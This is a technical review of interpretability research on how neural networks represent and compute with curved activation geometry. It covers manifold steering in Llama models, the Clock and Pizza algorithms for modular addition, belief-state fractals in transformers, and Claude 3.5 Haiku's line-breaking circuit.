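In their abstract, Wurgaft and colleagues call geometry "the proper object for enabling principled control via intervention on internals". They describe the activation and behaviour manifolds as two images of one conceptual structure. On this view, steering requires finding the right geometry rather than the right direction, and linear steering often produces incoherent text because it treats activation space as flat.

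They express this by defining the length of a path π through activation space as

L(π) = ∫ √(π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇) dt

where π̇ is the path's velocity and the matrix G sets the cost of a small step. If G is the identity matrix, the shortest path is a straight line. If steps cost more where natural activations are rare, the shortest path follows the activation manifold. A third choice is G = JᵀJ, where J contains the derivatives of the square-root probabilities with respect to the activation, so that a step costs as much as it changes the output. Wurgaft and colleagues claim that the second and third choices lead to approximately the same paths.

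Goodfire's companion article, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, attributes both manifolds to the cyclic structure of the training data. It also stresses that the two did not have to match, since a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

Earlier work by an overlapping team supports the same case with a variable the model has to estimate. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's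 predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle.

The researchers then steered last-layer activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Steering along a straight line made the outputs much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along a spline through the average activations kept their standard deviation close to 100.

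An exactly normal distribution would not have needed the curve. Apart from a constant, the logit for the number x would be

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

With σ fixed, these logits change linearly with μ, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. The extra spread must arise because the model's logits depart from this ideal, or because the normalisation before the final matrix rescales the activation. Whether steering needs a curved route here therefore depends on how the model turns activations into probabilities, not on the idea of a mean.

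Sarfati and colleagues also separate the geometry of encoding from the geometry of readout. They trained linear probes to recognise each mean, and the probes' directions formed a smooth family of their own. Steering along one fixed probe direction again widened the spread. Changing direction smoothly along the family kept the spread stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Peronnet's notebook *The Shape of Beliefs* replicates the study, extends it to 90 cities and their monuments, and notes that some of the original settings are unclear.

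### A readout that does no arithmetic

These experiments show that changing the activation changes the output, and that the path of the change matters. They are much weaker evidence of how Llama works out which day comes four days after Monday, as a toy readout shows.

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The rest of the network computes a logit for each day, equal to 5 times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At Monday's position, Monday gets 76% of the probability, and Sunday and Tuesday get 12% each. If we steer from Monday to Thursday along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each at the halfway point. Halfway along the straight line, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, so all the logits are closer to zero and the probability is more spread out. Tuesday and Wednesday then get 29% each,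 and Saturday, which is opposite the midpoint of the arc, gets 4%.

The toy network reproduces the difference in naturalness without doing any arithmetic. Its output would be the same whether earlier layers had added angles or looked up the answer in a table. It would also pass the reverse test perfectly. The seven probabilities determine both coordinates of the activation, so only activations on the circle can produce the outputs found along it.

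Wurgaft and colleagues' design is close to this situation. They chose a late layer so that the geometry would already be fully computed, and only about three layers remain after it. Earlier work located the sum in such calendar questions at layer 18. Averaging by correct answer also removes most traces of the starting day and the number of days added. When the researchers grouped activations in Llama 3.1 70B by both correct answer and number added, they found a stack of circles, with less certain outputs for larger numbers. They acknowledge that they manipulate the output directly in all their experiments, and they leave an algorithm's intermediate variables to future work.

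Good steering near the output may not require a fitted curve either. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study activations that a model converts directly into probabilities. They argue that distances between these activations should depend on the output distributions. They also prove that a steering method built on linear probes changes the target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. For number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, interventions that ignore the curve also work.

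### What the reverse test adds

Forward steering does not rule out that many other routes would give equally natural outputs. The reverse test makes this less likely, at least among the routes it searched. The optimised paths began on the straight line and moved towards the activation curve because that made the outputs match better. The model's last layers must therefore be sensitive to the shape of the curve.

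Three choices made this result easier to obtain. The search could use only the first 32 principal components, which come from the same activations as the curve. The R² counts only deviations within the few directions that the curve spans. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty that kept the lengths of the activations close to normal, to discourage what they call a high-norm shortcut. Such a shortcut could exist only if activations off the curve could also produce natural outputs.

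The result also depends on which outputs the researchers target. In the video network, when they targeted the shortest path between two output distributions without requiring it to stay on the behaviour manifold, the optimised activations left the activation manifold. Distances between outputs do not determine the curve unless the researchers also require the intermediate outputs to look natural.

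### Repeating the comparison on equal terms

A more basic weakness of the forward test is that its two conditions differ in more than the shape of the route. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation on the straight line, but on the curve they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation.

When *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both routes to 64 dimensions, the advantage in energy almost disappeared.

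| Task | Energy on the straight line | Energy on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 |

The weekday result is hard to interpret because the target day was the most likely token for only 29% of pairs at the end of either route. For months and ages, both routes reached the target every time, and the straight line had slightly lower energy. For months, letters and ages, the curve still took the model through more of the intermediate values than the straight line did, reaching 95% of them for ages. The rerun therefore supports the finding that steering along the curve takes the model through values in order. But much of the original 2.8-fold advantage in naturalness may have come from replacing different amounts of the activation.

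Oozeer and colleagues also computed JᵀJ explicitly for weekdays and used it to find shortest paths through the full activation space. A weekday was the most likely token at every point on these paths, and the energy fell to 0.0085. They caution that part of the improvement comes from replacing the whole activation. A trained approximation gave the same results on weekdays, but on ages the energy was 0.53 and the paths passed through only 14% of the ages in between. They do not know whether the method or insufficient training is responsible for the results on ages. Until that is settled, the claim that output-based and activation-based paths coincide has little support beyond the original reverse test.

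### Training a model towards an ideal shape

If geometry drives behaviour, improving the geometry should improve the answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* by asking Llama 3.1 8B which month falls a given number of months, up to 95, after a starting month. They trained a small addition to the model's weights, rewarding the model only for placing the starting month and the number of months added at ideal positions on circles at layer 18. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they got by training on the correct answers.

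A second experiment complicates this apparently strong evidence for a causal role. The researchers copied the improved positions on the circles into the original model without changing the rest of its activations. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training on the circles had evidently changed other parts of the activations, and the gain depended on those changes too.

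The same pattern appeared when the model predicted where lines of text break. Training on the geometry alone reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while copying the improved geometry into the original model reduced it only to 12.9.

Todd and colleagues regard the training gains as functional validation of earlier accounts of how the model performs these tasks. The gains show that the geometry is a useful training target, but the copying experiments are evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that the model answers better because its circles are cleaner. The circles may still matter, since probes fitted to plain addition may have captured only part of what later layers use. The copying experiments are also compatible with the steering results, which come from moving the representation of the answer at layer 28 rather than cleaning up the representations of the inputs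 to the sum.

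## Small trained networks whose algorithm can be worked out in full

Neither patching activations nor steering close to the output can distinguish a model that adds angles from one that looks up stored sums. Researchers can study small networks more directly by running every possible input and inspecting every weight. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

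### Addition by trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training and eventually answered almost all of the others correctly. They concluded that it works in three steps, each of which uses a frequency w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k:

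- The embedding places a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb), so both numbers lie on a circle.
- The attention and MLP layers compute cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and the matching formula for the sine.
- The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The network did this at five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full cycle of 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4. The frequencies a network adopts seem to depend on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026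 study of two-layer networks, traces them to the random weights at the start of training.

The evidence for the algorithm came largely from the weights. The matrix that converts neuron activity into logits was closely approximated by ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency w. Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along these directions. Removing the ten directions from the activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing, while keeping only those directions halved the original loss. This is stronger evidence than ablating a probe's directions, because Nanda and colleagues took the directions from the weights the model uses to compute its logits.

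Their account also explained an odd delay in training. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, then made little progress on new pairs for the next 8,000. But the loss computed from the five key frequencies alone was already falling during that time, so the general algorithm was forming well before the network's answers on new pairs improved much.

These tests establish that the MLP neurons' activity represents the angle of a + b. They show less clearly how the network multiplies a function of a by a function of b, which can be done in more than one way.

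### One circle and two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with standard attention and one with constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight regardless of their values. Both networks placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used the circles differently.

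"The Clock and the Pizza" calls Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. A standard attention head can do this, since the weight it gives one number can depend on the other, and that weight multiplies what the head copies. A head with constant attention can only add the coordinates of a to those of b.

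The network with constant attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. At a single frequency, the logits for candidate c are proportional to

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. Three sums on a clock face, where each hour takes up 30 degrees, illustrate this. The right answer to all three is 10, which lies at 300 degrees.

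| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Midpoint | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 6 | 120° and 180° | (−0.75, 0.43) | 150° | 300° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 1 | 270° and 30° | (0.43, −0.25) | 330° | 660°, or 300° | 0.50 |
| 2 + 8 | 60° and 240° | (0, 0) | none | none | 0 |

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, but the midpoints can fall on either side of the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives both sides the same angle. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

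The method fails for 2 + 8 because the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. The midpoint for 3 + 9 is also the centre, although the answer there is 0, so no later layer could recover the answer from this midpoint. The Clock has no such difficulty. Multiplying the coordinates of 2 and 8 gives

cos 60° cos 240° − sin 60° sin 240° = 0.5

sin 60° cos 240° + cos 60° sin 240° = −0.87

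and the point (0.5, −0.87) lies at 300 degrees, which is 10.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found that each main circle had a companion, on which the numbers advance twice as fast, that helps specifically with these nearly opposite pairs. On the clock face, 2 and 8 would both fall at 120 degrees on the companion circle. The network then favours the answer opposite this direction on the main circle, at 300 degrees, which is again 10. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and adding their companions raised it to 100%.

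### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues tested the networks for the two formulas by measuring gradient symmetry, the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. In the Pizza, the output depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit, and the gradients are equal. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's position depends on where the other number is, so the gradients usually differ.

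The Pizza's extra factor also makes the logit of the correct answer depend on a − b. Distance irrelevance is how much this logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio should be low for the Pizza and higher for the Clock.

| Test | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
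| Accuracy when only one circle remains | Does not depend on a − b | Falls to zero at certain values of a − b |

The last test replaced the embeddings with their projection onto a single circle. The network with constant attention then made errors where the Pizza formula predicts them, which is hard to explain if the network adds angles.

They also fitted both formulas to that network's logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that even the wrong algorithm can fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence without a comparison. On artificial logits generated by either algorithm, the terms of the other explained 81% of the variance. The overlap is high because |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is never negative and averages 0.64, so a large part of every Pizza logit is a Clock logit of constant size.

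Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of standard and constant attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks' scores switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

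### A dispute about the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm after all. They studied the numbers that MLP neurons receive before applying the ReLU, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In their model of a simple neuron, this input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

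where φ and ψ are phases that the neuron learned for the two numbers. The expression contains no product of a term in a and a term in b, so it leaves all the multiplication to the ReLU and later layers.

They proved that the phases determine the geometry. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a group, the neurons' inputs depend only on

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. Over all pairs, these points fill out a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs instead depend on the positions of both numbers separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) that the Clock is supposed to have before the MLP.

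To see which case occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four types: the two kinds of transformer, a network without attention that adds the two embeddings, and one without attention that concatenates them. The phases varied widely in the networks that concatenate the embeddings and were mostly close to equal in the other three types. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza network.

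Their results also cast doubt on the earlier tests. The network that places the embeddings side by side has high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetry, like a Clock, even though it has no attention to do the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the tests detect whether neurons have different phases for the two numbers. A Clock-like score is therefore poor evidence that attention multiplies, although the Pizza tests still show how constant attention handles opposite pairs.

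The claim that the two transformers use the same algorithm goes further than this evidence supports. Their distributions of gradient symmetry still differed widely, by 0.775 on a scale where identical distributions score 0. By the same measure, standard attention differed from the network that adds embeddings by 0.97. The researchers also found that some neurons in networks with standard attention receive an extra term that depends on a + b, which attention must have produced by multiplication. They regard attention as a weak nonlinearity that supplements the MLP.

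That additional term may matter more than its size suggests. If the neurons' inputs lay exactly on a disc, a Clock network reduced to one circle should be less accurate on numbers that are nearly opposite, but Zhong and colleagues found that its accuracy did not depend on a − b. The small variance outside the disc could explain the difference. Removing the additional term from the neurons and repeating the test with one circle would help check this.

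The dispute is partly about how much detail an algorithm should include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that many architectures share one strategy, in which the network uses each frequency to narrow down the answer and combines the results. Clock and Pizza both fit this description, because they differ only in how they combine a and b at a single frequency.

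It is well established that these networks often use circles at a few frequencies, and that a circle can support either algorithm. The Pizza algorithm also describes networks with constant attention well. It is unsettled how much of the multiplication in networks with standard attention happens before the MLP, and the shared disc alone is not enough to determine this.

### Predicting geometry from the task

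Another line of work starts from the computation a task requires and predicts the geometry. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer who sees only the tokens can assign to the hidden states.

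Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. On each step, it moves to each of the other states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's preferred token with probability α, or one of the other two with equal probability. If η is the current belief and token z arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT_z / (ηT_z · 1)

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T_z is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting z. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

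For example, if x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an observer who starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state has the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after one token 0. The process may change state before the next token, so the belief becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next token is also 0, the observer multiplies these values by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them, which gives (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

A belief consisting of three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each token moves the point differently, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues computed this fractal in advance, then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal.

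A regression can impose a shape on data, so they ran controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20% of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the model's predictions improved.

For Mess3, beliefs and next-token predictions have a similar geometry, so a transformer trained only to predict the next token might produce the fractal without tracking beliefs. Another experiment therefore used a process that emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. In this process, different beliefs can imply the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances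 between next-token predictions (0.31). The beliefs were linearly readable only from all the layers together, not from any single layer.

This is good evidence that the transformers retain the information an optimal predictor needs, but Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models perform Bayesian updating. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the random-bit task perfectly without a linear code for beliefs, so good prediction does not require one. They also cite recurrent networks that represent the same belief geometry. A recurrent network could apply the update rule one token at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the final fractal is not enough to determine how a network computed it.

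### How attention approximates the update

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the transformer's method. They trained one-layer models on Mess3 and compared the residual stream before and after the MLP. The final activations formed the expected fractal, but the activations after attention formed a different one.

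The difference follows from what one attention layer can do. Bayes' rule uses the previous belief to interpret each new token. An attention head in the first layer has no previous belief to work with, so it can only add up contributions from separate tokens. The researchers derived the best way to do this for Mess3:

belief ≈ π + Σ_n (1 − 3x)ⁿ v_n

Here π is the belief before any tokens, and v_n is how much the token n places back would change that belief if the observer saw no other tokens. A token's effect is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, because the process's current state depends less on its earlier state as time passes.

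With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the factor is 0.55. The table compares this sum with Bayes' rule after a run of identical tokens.

| Number of 0s seen | Probability of the matching state, by Bayes' rule | By adding contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overshoots because each repeated token contributes to it as new evidence, even though the observer already expects another 0. The MLP then moves the points to approximately the right positions.

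The trained models matched this account. Attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell off roughly as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The vectors that attention copied formed three clusters, one for each token, which pointed towards the corners of the triangle. The predicted intermediate fractal closely matched the observed one for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the discrepancies grew outside that range.

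The account also predicted when one attention head would be too few. If x is greater than 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay, so 1 − 3x is negative and a token's effect should change sign with each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should not be able to produce both signs. In this case, models with one head did worse and captured only part of the belief geometry. In models with two heads, the heads learned to copy vectors in opposite directions, one supplying the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

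This prediction about the architecture is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than the final fractal is. The explanation is incomplete because Piotrowski and colleagues describe what the MLP achieves but don't work out how its neurons do it. They also studied mainly one-layer models, and they expect more complicated behavior from deeper ones.

### Recurrent networks that reshape their representations

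In a recurrent network, the same units update their activity over time, so researchers can follow a representation as the network uses it. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, measured how far the network's state moves when an input variable changes slightly. If θ is the variable and x(t) is the state at time t, the squared rate of change is

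G(t) = ‖∂x(t)/∂θ‖²

A large G means the network keeps nearby values of θ well apart, and a G near zero means it barely distinguishes them.

In one task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue for which one mattered, then reported whether that signal was positive or negative. At first, it represented both signals about equally well. Over time, the representation shrank along the irrelevant signal and stretched along the relevant one near the boundary between positive and negative.

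In another task, the network saw two angles in turn and had to repeat them in order after a delay. Two angles define a point on a torus, and the network's states formed a torus that kept its shape during the delay. When the network recalled the first angle, the torus shrank along the second, and the reverse happened when it recalled the second. The direction that encoded the angle being recalled also lined up better with the output weights.

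Some of this shrinkage follows from the task, since a correct answer cannot depend on the irrelevant signal. But the network could have preserved the torus and rotated the required angle towards the output weights. The measurements show that it reshaped the torus and also changed its alignment, which a single picture of the torus would not have revealed. They do not identify the connections responsible. Pellegrino and Chadwick note that these can differ between networks with the same geometry.

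### From small networks to large ones

It is easier to refute a general rule with small networks than to establish one. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both use circular representations, so finding a circle is not enough to identify the algorithm, but this does not show that large models use either one. A network trained only on modular addition can devote all its weights to that task, and researchers can check its answer to every question. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to perform harder tasks.

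Work on small networks carries over to larger models best as a set of predictions to test. Researchers can look for errors at particular values of a − b, or for an intermediate geometry that only one algorithm would produce. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) analyses individual neurons in this way to study addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can also use small networks to check the methods themselves. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses Shai and colleagues' Mess3 transformer to test whether intervening along probe directions has the expected effect, because the correct output for any altered belief is known exactly.

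The evidence for belief states is less clear in language models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text with eight hidden states built into it. A linear regression from the best layer predicted the optimal beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an optimal observer. This suggests the model tracks a noisy version of the belief.

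*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave the pretrained model OLMo-2-1B sequences from a hidden Markov process. A linear probe recovered the correct belief well, but intervening on that belief had no effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the whole residual stream at the chosen site also had no effect, which suggests that the model does not rely on that site for its predictions. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the model uses beliefs elsewhere.

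## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Studying a large model on a narrow task it performs reliably gives researchers some of the control they have over small networks. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their study, first published in October 2025, is the fullest account of a production model computing with representation manifolds. They traced one computation from the lengths of individual tokens to the decision to start a new line, and described most of its steps as operations on curves.

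### The task

Training text includes source code, emails and court rulings whose lines all stop at about the same width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to detect when the current line is full. But its input is a list of token numbers, which do not show how many characters each token contains.

The study's main example has lines of up to 50 characters. The text describes the chemical element with atomic number 13, and its last line stops after "also called", at 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but that word and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. If the text describes element 50 instead, "tin" brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

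To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width, the difference between them, and the length of the next word. None of these appears in the input. To vary them systematically, the researchers removed the newlines from a range of prose and put them back at the last word boundary within k characters, for k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Haiku inferred the width from the earlier lines, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability, whatever the width.

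### How attribution graphs showed where to look

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether they needed a dictionary of features, but they made little progress. In some cases they probed for a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately. They also didn't expect to find the line width only at newline tokens, and they began with regressions for a single direction. A probe tests only the variable and location the researcher chooses, so they could not learn from the probes that they had chosen badly.

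They then built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. On the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line both fed into features for the distance from the line limit. These distance features and a feature for saying "aluminum" together activated features that predict a newline.

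The graph identified dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but neither the graph nor the passages that activated them showed how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers averaged each feature's activity by character count on the synthetic text, where the counts were labeled.

This is one team's recollection of its own work, not a controlled comparison of methods. Later teams found a similar curve in open models with probes and PCA, but they already knew from the Haiku study which variable to label. The episode is still good evidence that the usual procedure depends heavily on which variable researchers choose.

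### Ten features along one curve

The activity of ten features in the first layers varied smoothly with the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, and for most counts two were active at once. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for instance, one covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. Features for higher counts had wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place.

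The features' ranges overlapped, which suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve. The average activations for each count traced the six-dimensional curve described earlier, confirming this. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters, so the model's early estimate is somewhat imprecise.

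Two experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing its subspace at one early layer had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a newline. For the second experiment, the researchers gave the model a false count at the end of the aluminum prompt, by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this at three neighbouring layers, and changed the count at the preceding token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The substitution is the more informative experiment because each false count should change the decision in a specific way. However, they report it for only one prompt.

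### Why the curve ripples

As the counts for two points on the curve move apart, the similarity between the points drops below zero, then rises again, and can become positive for quite distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and explain it as a side effect of fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

Suppose a model needs 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. With 150 dimensions this is easy. With only a few, the best approximation keeps the largest components of the table of similarities. If the values lie on a circle, these components are sines and cosines, as they were for the months. Here is an example with five dimensions, in which φ is the position on the circle:

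v(φ) = (1, √2 cos φ, √2 sin φ, √2 cos 2φ, √2 sin 2φ) / √5

The similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is then (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

| Separation | Similarity on a plain circle | Similarity on the five-dimensional curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

All the vectors have length one, as on the plain circle, but neighbouring points are about 41% farther apart, so the model can tell close values apart more easily. The drawback is the ringing in the last column, where opposite points are slightly similar. The terms in 2φ also produce the ripples in three-dimensional plots of such a curve.

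Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. In Haiku, sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of the variance in the count curve than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as any set of that size can. The fit is imperfect partly because Haiku's curve is stretched, with coarser distinctions at higher counts.

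Karkada and colleagues explain ripples with nearly the same mathematics, but they build their table of similarities from how often words occur together. No word stands for "42 characters into the line", so word co-occurrence cannot supply the table directly here. The need to distinguish nearby counts is a more natural explanation. That argument shows that a rippled curve is efficient, but it doesn't establish that training produced the curve for that reason.

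### Lining up the count with the width

Each newline token represents the width of the line it ends, on a separate curve from the character count. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier newline. In the attribution graph, one attention head appeared to make this comparison. Its most important input feature at the newline was active when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and its most important input feature at the current token was active for counts of 35 to 50.

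The researchers trained one probe for each count and one for each width, then passed the probes' directions through the head's query and key weights. Before this step, the direction for a count was most similar to the direction for the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count i had a cosine similarity of about 1 with the direction for a width slightly greater than i. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

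The five-dimensional example shows how one matrix can do this for every width. If we rotate the pair of coordinates in φ by an angle δ and the pair in 2φ by 2δ, every point slides along the curve by δ. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees, and a head's weights map the count curve onto the width curve after sliding it by 10 degrees, or five characters. For a count i and a width k, the angle between the two points is then

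Δ = 2(k − i − 5) degrees

The attention score is highest when k − i = 5, whether the width k is 50 or 150. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, without a separate rule for each width.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear map can slide a curve made of sines and cosines along itself, but that this is generally not possible for the rippled curves from their simulation. Efficient packing alone therefore doesn't explain how the heads can use the curve.

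They also argue that the model could not detect the end of a line if it stored the character count and line width as plain numbers along a single dimension, because the head's score would then be proportional to their product. With 45 characters on a line of width 50, the product is 2,250. With 45 characters on a line of width 100, it is 4,500, even though the line has room for 55 more. The score keeps growing with the width, so no threshold would mark the end of the line. Deciding which of two numbers is larger does not require a score that peaks when they are close, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B can make that comparison along straight directions.

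The paper's other objection to a line is that it gives poor resolution. To keep 150 counts a fixed distance apart on a line, the model would need some very long vectors. Layer normalisation makes this worse, because it removes most differences in length. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2) point 18 degrees apart, but (1, 149) and (1, 150) differ by less than 0.003 degrees. Points on a curve can be well separated even when their vectors have similar lengths. Rotation needs only two dimensions, so the need for resolution accounts for the other four.

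### Several heads with different offsets

The output of a single head of this kind is ambiguous because it rises and then falls as the line fills up, so two different distances can produce the same value. In the study's example, a head responds similarly when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. At several layers, Haiku has sets of about three such heads, which the study calls boundary heads. Each head in a set lines up the curves with a different offset.

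In one set of heads, the first head's output changed most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remained, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output varied almost entirely along one line. The sum of their outputs traced a curve in two dimensions, with the different distances to the end of the line evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions captured 92% of the variance in the directions for characters remaining. As before, removing them affected the loss mainly at newlines, and replacing the estimate on the aluminum prompt changed the model's prediction of a newline.

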